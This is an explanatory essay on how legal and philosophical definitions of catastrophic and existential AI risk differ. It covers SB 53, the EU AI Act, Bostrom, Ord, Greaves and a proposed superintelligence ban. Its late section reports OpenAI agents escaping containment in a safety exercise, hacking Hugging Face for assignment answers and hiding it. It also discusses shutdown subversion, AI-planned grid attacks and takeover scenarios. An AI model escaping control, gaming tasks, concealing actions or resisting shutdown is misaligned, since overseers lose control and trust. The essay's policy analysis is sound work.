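# How catastrophic and existential risk should be defined for AI regulation

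## What a legal definition of catastrophe has to do

The terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" refer to the worst outcomes that a technology, disease or natural disaster could cause. Philosophers and disaster planners had used them for years before legislators applied them to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers of powerful AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Governor Newsom Signs Groundbreaking AI Legislation into Law* (2025). The European Union's AI Act attaches comparable duties to "systemic risk", and AI companies have built their own safety frameworks around "severe harm". These terms differ in meaning, and "catastrophic"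 alone has several meanings. The harm required ranges from about 50 deaths to human extinction.

### One power cut under several definitions

Suppose that a criminal group uses an AI model to break into the control systems of a city's electricity network, and the city has no power for two days. Hospitals run on generators, traffic lights and payment terminals fail, and some people die. Engineers then restore the supply and the city recovers. This is not far-fetched. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported on tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and had them work out the steps of an attack. Three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. (Planning an attack is still a good deal less than carrying one out.)

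Whether the power cut is a catastrophe depends on the definition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class regional power outages as local risks. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and "existential" for harm that does not allow recovery. One city falls far short of that threshold. But their examples of catastrophe include an attack that cripples a single nation's critical infrastructure, which for almost any nation would also affect less than a tenth of humanity, so they do not apply the threshold strictly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the level of a catastrophe at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate headings for "critical system risks" and "catastrophic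 and existential risks", and a two-day power cut fits more naturally under the first.

Other definitions set much lower thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. The power cut could well reach that threshold. It could also exceed the one in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from eighteen days before its signature, a cyberattack counts only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If the criminals directed the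 model step by step, the power cut would not qualify under the cyberattack heading, even if it killed 500 people.

The same event can fall above or below a threshold of 50 deaths depending on how the deaths are counted and over how many days. In April 2025, a blackout unrelated to AI hit mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. Officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares the deaths that occurred with the number expected without a blackout, and estimates 167 additional deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after it, with a plausible range from 28 to 300. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* gives a similar estimate of 84 and 83 additional deaths on the two days that followed. Over the whole week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found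 no clear excess, perhaps because the blackout brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days. These figures cover most of a country and do not carry over to one city.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers have settled definitions of hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to AI. A model that can plan attacks on a power grid is one example. Harm is the damage itself, such as deaths, injuries and destroyed property. Severity is the amount of harm, and probability is the chance that it occurs, usually over a stated period. Risk is the combination of probability and severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

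The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an attack that kills 100 people comes to one expected death a year. So does a one-in-ten-million chance of an attack that kills ten million. Few people would call these the same problem, which is one reason to define severe harms separately instead of regulating expected harm alone. Regulators in other industries often set a lower permitted frequency for accidents with more deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that limits pairing frequency with severity are much more common in regulation than a single value, at least for fatalities.

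A catastrophic risk is the chance that a catastrophe will happen, so a developer can run one for years without anyone dying. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for severity, but for probability it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Two developers might agree that an attack on the grid would kill more than 50 people but disagree on whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it is material, and the definition doesn't settle the question.

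### Why laws single out frontier models

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Koessler and colleagues adopt a government definition on which frontier systems "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They point out that an earlier version used the phrase "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the frontier moves as models improve, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category.

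It is hard to write a statute around a frontier that keeps moving, so legislators have mostly defined the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties fall only on developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

One reason to regulate only these models is that new dangerous abilities tend to appear at the frontier first. Governments said so in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which Bengio and colleagues cite for their own focus on frontier risks. Regulating them is also more practical. Koessler and colleagues think the risks could stem largely from a small number of decisions by a few companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, and a regulator can watch a few companies more easily than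 millions of users. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Confining the duties to a handful of rich companies at least limits the damage if policymakers act too early.

The Frenos tests complicate this approach. Sabin reported that three models the researchers considered frontier models produced working attack plans in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, while the best foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did so in 36.2%. At least for attacks on industrial systems, frontier status seems to be an imprecise guide to how dangerous a model is.

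### The four jobs of a definition

A definition of catastrophe has no effect until a legislator attaches a rule to it, and the rule can be of quite different kinds.

A legal definition of catastrophe may determine who has duties. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has transparency and copyright obligations, but only providers of models with systemic risk must meet the risk-management obligations of Article 55. In California, computation and revenue determine which companies the law covers, and "catastrophic risk" plays no part at that stage.

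The California definition determines which risks a large developer must assess. The developer has to describe how it finds out whether its models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments for models it uses internally. It does not have to assess harms outside the definition in this way. For instance, the bill excludes losses in share value, so a developer could ignore the chance that its model sets off a stock market crash, provided that no one is hurt and no other property is lost.

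A definition can also determine what a developer must report. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", a term that includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Act has a separate term, "serious incident", for malfunctions and other incidents involving AI systems, and a single death is enough to qualify. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", so on the plain wording a two-day power cut without casualties might not qualify, because power was restored.

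Finally, a definition can settle when the state may intervene, for example by stopping a release. SB 53 does not go this far; the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible stronger rule, under which a company whose estimated risk exceeds a limit has to notify the regulator, who may have a veto. The wording matters much more here than in a reporting rule, because the regulator has to decide before any harm has occurred, and a mistake either keeps a harmless product off the market or lets a dangerous one through.

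### Severity lines and thresholds

People in this field use "threshold" for several things, some of them measured in different units. Koessler and colleagues noted that OpenAI once called its limits on model capabilities "risk thresholds".

- A **severity line** is the amount of harm at which a definition begins to apply, such as the 50 deaths in SB 53. It leaves open how likely the harm has to be.
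- A **risk threshold** is a maximum acceptable combination of probability and severity. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.
- A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reproduce, covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. There are no deaths in it and no probabilities.
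- A **compute threshold** is an amount of training computation above which a rule covers a model. Under the AI Act, the presumption is that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the California figure.

Koessler and colleagues see the last three as a chain of proxies. Developers can measure computation easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to risk. Capabilities are a better guide but require testing. Risk is what society cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI because it depends on things outside the model. If every electricity company repaired its control systems, the risk from the model in the example would fall while its capabilities stayed the same. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter, capability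 thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

Companies use different kinds of thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", whereas OpenAI's thresholds refer to what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same model could reach OpenAI's "High" level, one step below "Critical", without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

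### Four tests

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. A definition should exclude cases that need no regulation and include those that do. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable, and flexible enough to outlast technical change. Some of these requirements are legally binding. European Union law may not go further than its objectives require, and in the United States a statute so vague that people have to guess at its meaning violates due process. Schuett used the list to argue that "AI" is too broad and vague a term to set the scope of a law, and that legislators should name the specific risks they want to reduce. Definitions of catastrophe are attempts to name such risks, so it seems fair to hold them to the same standard. With one addition, his requirements can be reduced to four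 tests, which apply equally to definitions from philosophers, legislatures and companies.

A legal definition of catastrophe has to be clear enough to apply in advance. Schuett distinguishes between precision and practicability. A threshold of "more than 50 deaths" is precise but impractical, because a developer cannot tell before release whether a model will meet it. A threshold for training computation is both precise and practical, because the developer already has the figure. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) adds that non-specialists must be able to administer a definition.

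A legal definition of catastrophe should be hard to evade. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe how a developer could stay under a compute threshold and still get the capabilities of a model above it. The developer could build on an existing model, or use less computation to train the model and more when it answers. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation to answer can usually make up for about 100 times less in training, within limits. These methods don't work against a severity threshold, but a company may be able to evade the conditions attached to it. For example, it could argue that the harm came from two incidents rather than one, or that an employee was nominally supervising the model.

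A legal definition of catastrophe has to match the duty it triggers. Filing a report is a small burden for a company, so a definition that triggers reports can include some events that turn out to be minor. The same definition would be a poor basis for banning a model. Schuett's point about over-inclusiveness applies here, but what counts as too broad depends on which of the four jobs the definition has.

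A legal definition of catastrophe should cover the harms that motivated it, and SB 53's does not fully do so. The committee's analysis warned that malicious groups, including state-sponsored ones, could use AI for large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Yet the bill's cyberattack category excludes any attack that people meaningfully supervise, and such groups would probably supervise theirs. Legislators could delete that condition, but the requirement that the model "materially contribute" to the harm would then matter much more, because it would have to exclude attacks in which the model only tidied up the criminals' code.

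## Existential risk: extinction and permanent loss of potential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. This is at the opposite end of the range of definitions from thresholds like SB 53's 50 deaths. The philosophers who developed the concept wanted to identify disasters from which humanity never recovers, and a death count doesn't reliably identify them. A war could kill most people alive and leave survivors who rebuild within a few centuries, while a world dictatorship could ruin the future and kill comparatively few. A legislator who uses the concept therefore has to know what "potential" means and how to tell whether it has been lost.

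### Bostrom's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), where he sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom calls global disasters that allow recovery "endurable", including a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify as existential either, although it might destroy the cities involved.

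Whether something is a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because nobody could be sure. A law based on this principle would judge a developer by the evidence available before release, even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

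Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition to cover "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divided existential catastrophes into four classes, each defined in relation to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

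- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation may collapse for good, collapse again and again, or level off.
- Flawed realization: humanity gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Bostrom's examples include a wealthy civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience.
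- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

According to Bostrom, the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, whereas those for flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. A legislator who wanted to avoid moral philosophy might therefore adopt only the first two. But stagnation includes a world where progress stops a little above today's level, even if billions of people live there in peace and good health for a million years. A parliament would probably not accept Bostrom's classification of such a world as an existential catastrophe.

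The reason for setting the bar so high comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents every future generation. Most people think the opposite. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, extinction would prevent at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth about 100 million lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live, which many philosophers dispute.

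### What "potential" means

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He explicitly excludes new dark ages from which humanity would emerge. He lists the possible permanent outcomes as a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. His definition does not mention technological maturity, so whether it covers the peaceful world that stops progressing depends on how one reads "potential".

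Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compared several readings of "potential" and concluded that the most workable is expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Almost nothing would destroy potential if it meant the value of the best future still possible, because some minuscule chance of recovery always remains. Defining it as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible from now on would exclude many of the cases that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a catastrophe precisely because people are not going to act well.

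Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a definition of this kind. They count an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys much of the expected value of the future. Greaves wrote the condition as a formula. In simplified notation, let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, V<sub>C</sub> its expected value if event C happens, and V<sub>X</sub> its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

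V − V<sub>C</sub> > α (V − V<sub>X</sub>)

where α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% and adds that 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose V is 100 and V<sub>X</sub> is 0. A dictatorship takes over the world, and there is a 1% chance that people will overthrow it and regain their old prospects. If the future is worthless unless they do, its expected value falls to 1. The loss is 99, which is catastrophic whether α is 50% or 90%. If the chance of escape is 30%, the loss is 70, which is catastrophic at 50% but not at 90%. So the formula gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen α, estimated the odds of escape and put a value on the whole human future.

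### Three hard cases

Suppose a few thousand people survive an engineered pandemic and their descendants never rebuild. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, none has occurred until the last of them dies. Bostrom would class the case as permanent stagnation, and Ord would class it as an unrecoverable collapse. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the answer depends on the odds of recovery at the time. If the survivors began with a 90% chance of a full recovery, the pandemic destroyed only about a tenth of the future's expected value, so it was not an existential catastrophe, even though they never recovered.

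The chance that survivors of a collapse would fail to rebuild remains unclear. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that they might have no easily mined coal and oil left, though records of lost technology would help them. By 2013 he thought that anyone predicting a permanent collapse needed to explain why recovery would fail. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that permanent collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

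Cotton-Barratt and Ord tested the other definitions on the example of a world dictatorship that prevents all rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. A definition based on extinction counts the volcano as the catastrophe, although the regime had done most of the damage long before. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover, but gives no clear answer if there is a slight chance of escape. Denying that such a takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, but calling it one seems odd if people later break free, because the loss was then not permanent. Their expected-value definition counts the takeover whether or not people escape. If the hope of escape later disappears, it counts that as a second catastrophe.

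Greaves describes a version that would be even harder for a regulator, in which advanced AI has made the dictatorship permanent but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else has good reason to expect a successful revolt within their lifetimes. An existential catastrophe has already happened, but the people who would want to report it are not in a position to know.

In the last case, AI systems run the economy and the government, and people are healthy and well fed but can no longer change any important decision. Grey and Segerie classify permanent disempowerment as an existential risk. They use a separate term, "ikigai risks" (from the Japanese word for a purpose in life), for futures in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose. This case seems to fit both categories.

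Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a future in which conscious AI systems flourish might be a success. If the systems were unconscious, the same future could be a flawed realization, which he classes as an existential risk. Ord also extends the word to any new moral agents that humans create, in a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Politicians who want people to stay in charge probably don't expect that a definition of existential risk might depend on whether a computer is conscious.

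### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns sudden events. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view. Her example is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips kills people so that they cannot switch it off. She contrasts the decisive view with an accumulative view, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's institutions until an event the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

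Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and citizens no longer trust their governments, which watch them constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack is much larger than a two-day power cut in one city, but it is so destructive partly because society was already weakened.

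The figures are part of a thought experiment, and the claim that most needs support is that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, giving COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world economy was growing again the following year, so it is not evidence that recovery fails. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the risk is catastrophic rather than existential, and this seems easier to defend.

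"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over economies and governments without a collapse. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do the same work for less, competition pushes companies and states to replace people, even when their leaders would prefer not to. People then lose the leverage that their work gave them. The losses reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can lobby governments that no longer depend on those workers' taxes. Eventually people can't reverse the process. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and Grey and Segerie likewise write that systemic risks "don't require any single AI system to behave badly".

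Much depends on whether people would act while they still could. Voters might tax or restrict automation long before their labour became worthless, since a slow process would give them time to notice. But a country that did so could fall behind its rivals, and the owners of the AI systems would have money to oppose the restrictions.

Definitions that refer to an event can miss slow catastrophes. Suppose that ten developments each remove a fifth of the expected value that remains. Together they remove about 89% of it, but each falls well short of 50%, so none is an existential catastrophe under the formula unless someone treats the whole series as one event. Kasirzadeh's answer is to use different institutions for sudden and gradual catastrophes. For sudden ones she proposes central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for gradual ones a network of bodies that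 monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk.

### The case against using the concept in law

The argument against making "existential risk" a legal trigger has four premises.

1. A developer must be able to work out before acting whether a legal trigger applies, and a court must be able to check this afterwards.
2. Whether an outcome is existential depends on what humanity's potential is, and people disagree deeply about that.
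3. Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent until it is too late to prevent it.
4. No court could learn to apply the term from experience.

If all four are true, the term should not decide who has duties or whom the state punishes.

The premise about legal triggers follows from Schuett's requirements that legal definitions be precise and practicable. People also disagree about potential, and Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion". *Democratising Risk* traces the concept to a techno-utopian view on which a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, and failing to realise that value would be an existential catastrophe. People who do not share this view have no obvious reason to accept a law based on it. They also have a reason to fear such a law, because *Democratising Risk* notes that the same approach includes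 an overwhelming obligation to avoid existential catastrophe, "including through exceptional actions". If a cost-benefit analysis treated 10<sup>16</sup> lives as at stake, a regulator could justify almost any restriction that lowered the risk at all.

This objection has much less force against extinction, because whether humans still exist is not a matter of values. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it is sufficient, because everyone understands it. Legislators could follow their advice, but the statute would then leave out dictatorships and permanent collapse.

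Greaves supports the premise about permanence, arguing that someone speaking shortly after an AI-assisted takeover could not be certain it would last, however hopeless things looked. This point has limited force, because regulators of any risk act before the outcome is known. An inspector, for example, can close an unsafe dam before it bursts. However, the inspector can draw on records of past dam failures, and an AI regulator has no comparable record.

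The most serious problem with a legal definition of existential risk is probably that courts would have no earlier cases to help them apply it. Judges rely on such cases when they apply vague words like "reasonable". But as Bostrom observed in 2002, trial and error cannot work for existential risks. There would be no courts after an extinction and no independent courts under a permanent dictatorship. A court could still rule in advance, for instance on an application to block a model, but it would have to choose between experts' forecasts with nothing to check them against.

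The phrase has nevertheless appeared in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. As quoted in *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack, among other things, laws to protect humanity from "AI safety concerns and existential risks". An official would have to decide whether, say, India's laws provide that protection. That is easier than deciding whether a given model threatens humanity's potential, but it would still require a working definition of existential risk.

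### Two replies

Defenders of the concept can accept most of this and reply that the statute doesn't have to mention existential risk. Legislators can use the concept to decide what to worry about, then write a law about precursors, meaning things that come before the catastrophe and that an inspector can test for. Greaves describes a similar move in philosophy, replacing evaluative language with a description of the cases that matter most in practice. But the description covers only the cases its writer thought of, and someone with different beliefs about what is dangerous will think it covers the wrong ones.

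The other reply is that a law which leaves out existential risk lets developers ignore the worst outcome. This is only partly right for extinction. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths covers extinction if it comes about in one of the ways the statute lists. But once a developer has found a risk of more than 50 deaths, the threshold itself gives it no reason to work out whether the number could be eight billion. Outcomes that kill few people are a larger gap. A company could comply with a definition based on deaths and property damage without ever considering whether its models might help make a dictatorship permanent or leave people with no say in how they are governed.

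### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that relies on the precursor approach. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by what they can do. A system is superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if developers could easily give it such abilities. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

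Neither part of the definition requires anyone to count deaths or to find that a loss is permanent. The new regulator would also monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, which testers can look for before anyone is hurt. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident, mentioned in the sponsors' announcement, that shows why this is useful. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. A definition that starts at 50 deaths would be of little use here, but the sponsors' list of capabilities includes unauthorised hacking.

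The main definition is harder to apply. It does not specify whether "human" performance is that of an average adult or of the best expert in each field, or how many tasks make a broad range. On a generous reading of both, models already on sale may qualify. The threshold is also lower than the bill's name suggests, because a system that only matches people would fall under the ban. Kasirzadeh follows the usual convention, in which artificial general intelligence is comparable to human intelligence and superintelligence surpasses it. Sanders's office also used the usual meaning, referring to systems that "surpass human intelligence" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*.

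The statement in Gizmodo and the summary also differ on dangerous capabilities. The statement lists systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" among those that the bill would outlaw. In the summary, the regulator supervises the removal of such abilities. It is therefore unclear whether a developer whose model resists being switched off would have to fix the model or would already have broken the law.

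These details matter because the penalties are severe. People who violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law has the advantage that weapons-grade material is rare and laboratories can measure how enriched a sample is, whereas "human cognitive performance" has no comparable unit. Such open wording might be good enough for a reporting duty, but it may be too vague for an American criminal law.

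The reference to disempowering humanity brings back part of the original problem, because nobody can safely test whether a system could do it. A regulator would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities. "Undermining" the US government, by contrast, could describe something as limited as a successful disinformation campaign, which is far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

The ban also fits badly with Bostrom's idea of potential. He lists superintelligent minds among the things a technologically mature civilisation could build. He also lists a stable world regime that blocks further technological change among the possible causes of permanent stagnation. A worldwide ban that no later generation could lift might therefore be an existential catastrophe in his sense. Congress can repeal its statutes, so the bill would not create such a ban, but its supporters and Bostrom clearly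 have different futures in mind.

The definition covers a sudden takeover by a single powerful system better than it covers other routes to disaster. A specialised biology model that helped someone design an extinction-level virus would not match people across a broad range of tasks, so it might escape the ban. Whether the ban covers gradual disempowerment depends on what kind of system it takes to replace most workers. If it takes one system that can do most jobs, the ban would apply early. If a few hundred narrower systems are enough, each could stay below the threshold while people still lost their leverage. The temporary pause might stop some of those systems from being built, but it ends once the regulator has rules and a review process in place.

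## Global catastrophic risk and scales of severity

Global catastrophic risk usually means the risk of serious harm to human civilisation on a global scale, such as a disaster that kills millions of people, from which humanity may be able to recover. This category has one clear advantage for legislators over existential risk, because such disasters have happened before. Historians can study the Black Death and the two world wars, and courts and forecasters could refer to them. The difficulty is deciding how severe a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe.

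### Between 10,000 and 10 million deaths

The term "global catastrophic risk" came into general use with *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008). In their introduction, they admit that the term "lacks a sharp definition" and give two reference points instead. They count a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe even if some region escapes unharmed, but exclude one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake. They leave the thousandfold range between these points vague and see no need for a precise cut-off at that stage. It is therefore unclear whether a cyberattack that killed 200,000 people would qualify.

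Vague ranges tend to become more definite when other people use them. Baum's (2009) review of the book gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage "or more", which turns a clear example into a minimum.

Bostrom and Cirkovic also keep Bostrom's earlier scales for a disaster's scope (how many people it affects) and intensity (how badly it affects them). Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, and intensity runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal. A global catastrophe must be at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity. The Spanish flu meets both conditions. A recession in one country is too limited in scope, and global warming of a thousandth of a degree is too low in intensity.

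The meaning of "global" is less clear. Their diagram shows genocide as a local harm, but the text lists the Nazi genocides among past global catastrophes. The same list includes the An Shi and Taiping rebellions and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which each killed more than 10 million people, mostly within China. Apparently a disaster can count as global because of the number of deaths, wherever they occur. This matters for attacks on infrastructure, because destroying the power and water systems of one very large country might kill 10 million people while other countries still had power. A law that required damage in several countries would not cover such an attack.

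Other definitions use a share of the world's population. According to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a common definition refers to the death of "a significant fraction of all humans" or to a serious worldwide decline in well-being. Grey and Segerie's figure of a tenth of the population would now be about 800 million people, eighty times Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper reference point. A share has the advantage of keeping its meaning as the population grows. Ten million deaths would have been several per cent of humanity during the An Shi Rebellion in the eighth century, but would be about 0.12% today.

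Whether COVID-19 counts as a global catastrophe depends on the definition. Most estimates of excess deaths exceed 10 million, so the pandemic was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's reference point. Jehn and colleagues describe it as "one of the closest events to a GCR in recent history", which implies that it was not one.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress brought the term into American law in 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess and plan for such risks. The Act places no duties on companies and sets no minimum death toll. Its definitions, now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, describe global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization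 at the global scale". The Act limits existential risk to human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship would count as at most a global catastrophe.

Neither definition mentions critical infrastructure. It appears under a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which covers threats that may lead to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Because of the "or" before "significant harm", on the plain wording something that could destroy the American power grid is a global catastrophic *threat* even if every other country would be unharmed, although it may not pose a global catastrophic *risk*. Whether the Act supports treating infrastructure attacks as global catastrophes therefore depends on which of the two terms is being cited.

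An earlier version of the bill before the U.S. Congress defined a "catastrophic incident" as one that destroys, damages or interrupts "multiple levels of United States critical infrastructure" badly enough to threaten the health, safety or welfare of the civilian population. Legislators removed this wording. Under the Act as passed, a catastrophic incident can be a disruption that severely affects the population, infrastructure or economy of "an area". A power cut in one city could arguably meet that description while falling far short of the Act's definition of a global catastrophe.

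The U.S. Code requires officials to write a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophic incident. They must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are offline or destroyed, which may include energy, water, communications, transport and health care. They must also assume that state and local governments are largely unable to function and that the armed forces can do little to help, perhaps because they are fighting an armed or cyber conflict. The loss of infrastructure matters to these planners because it makes a catastrophe harder to survive, whatever the cause.

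The Act does not name AI, but its examples of threats include those from "emerging technologies". The first assessment for the government, by the research organisation RAND (2024), treated AI as one of six threats, along with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. The Act's vague reference to events that "set back" civilisation did little harm here, because including a threat that didn't belong would only have added an unnecessary chapter. A developer facing a fine would have much more reason to ask what the phrase means.

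### National emergencies and insured losses

Governments use lower thresholds when they plan for emergencies at home. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register rates the impact of national emergencies on five levels, the highest of which is "catastrophic". The Chinese proposal for AI emergencies, which borrows from the country's disaster relief plan, starts at dozens of casualties. Lower thresholds are reasonable for this purpose because a government has to prepare for events that would overwhelm its own hospitals, even if they harm no one in other countries.

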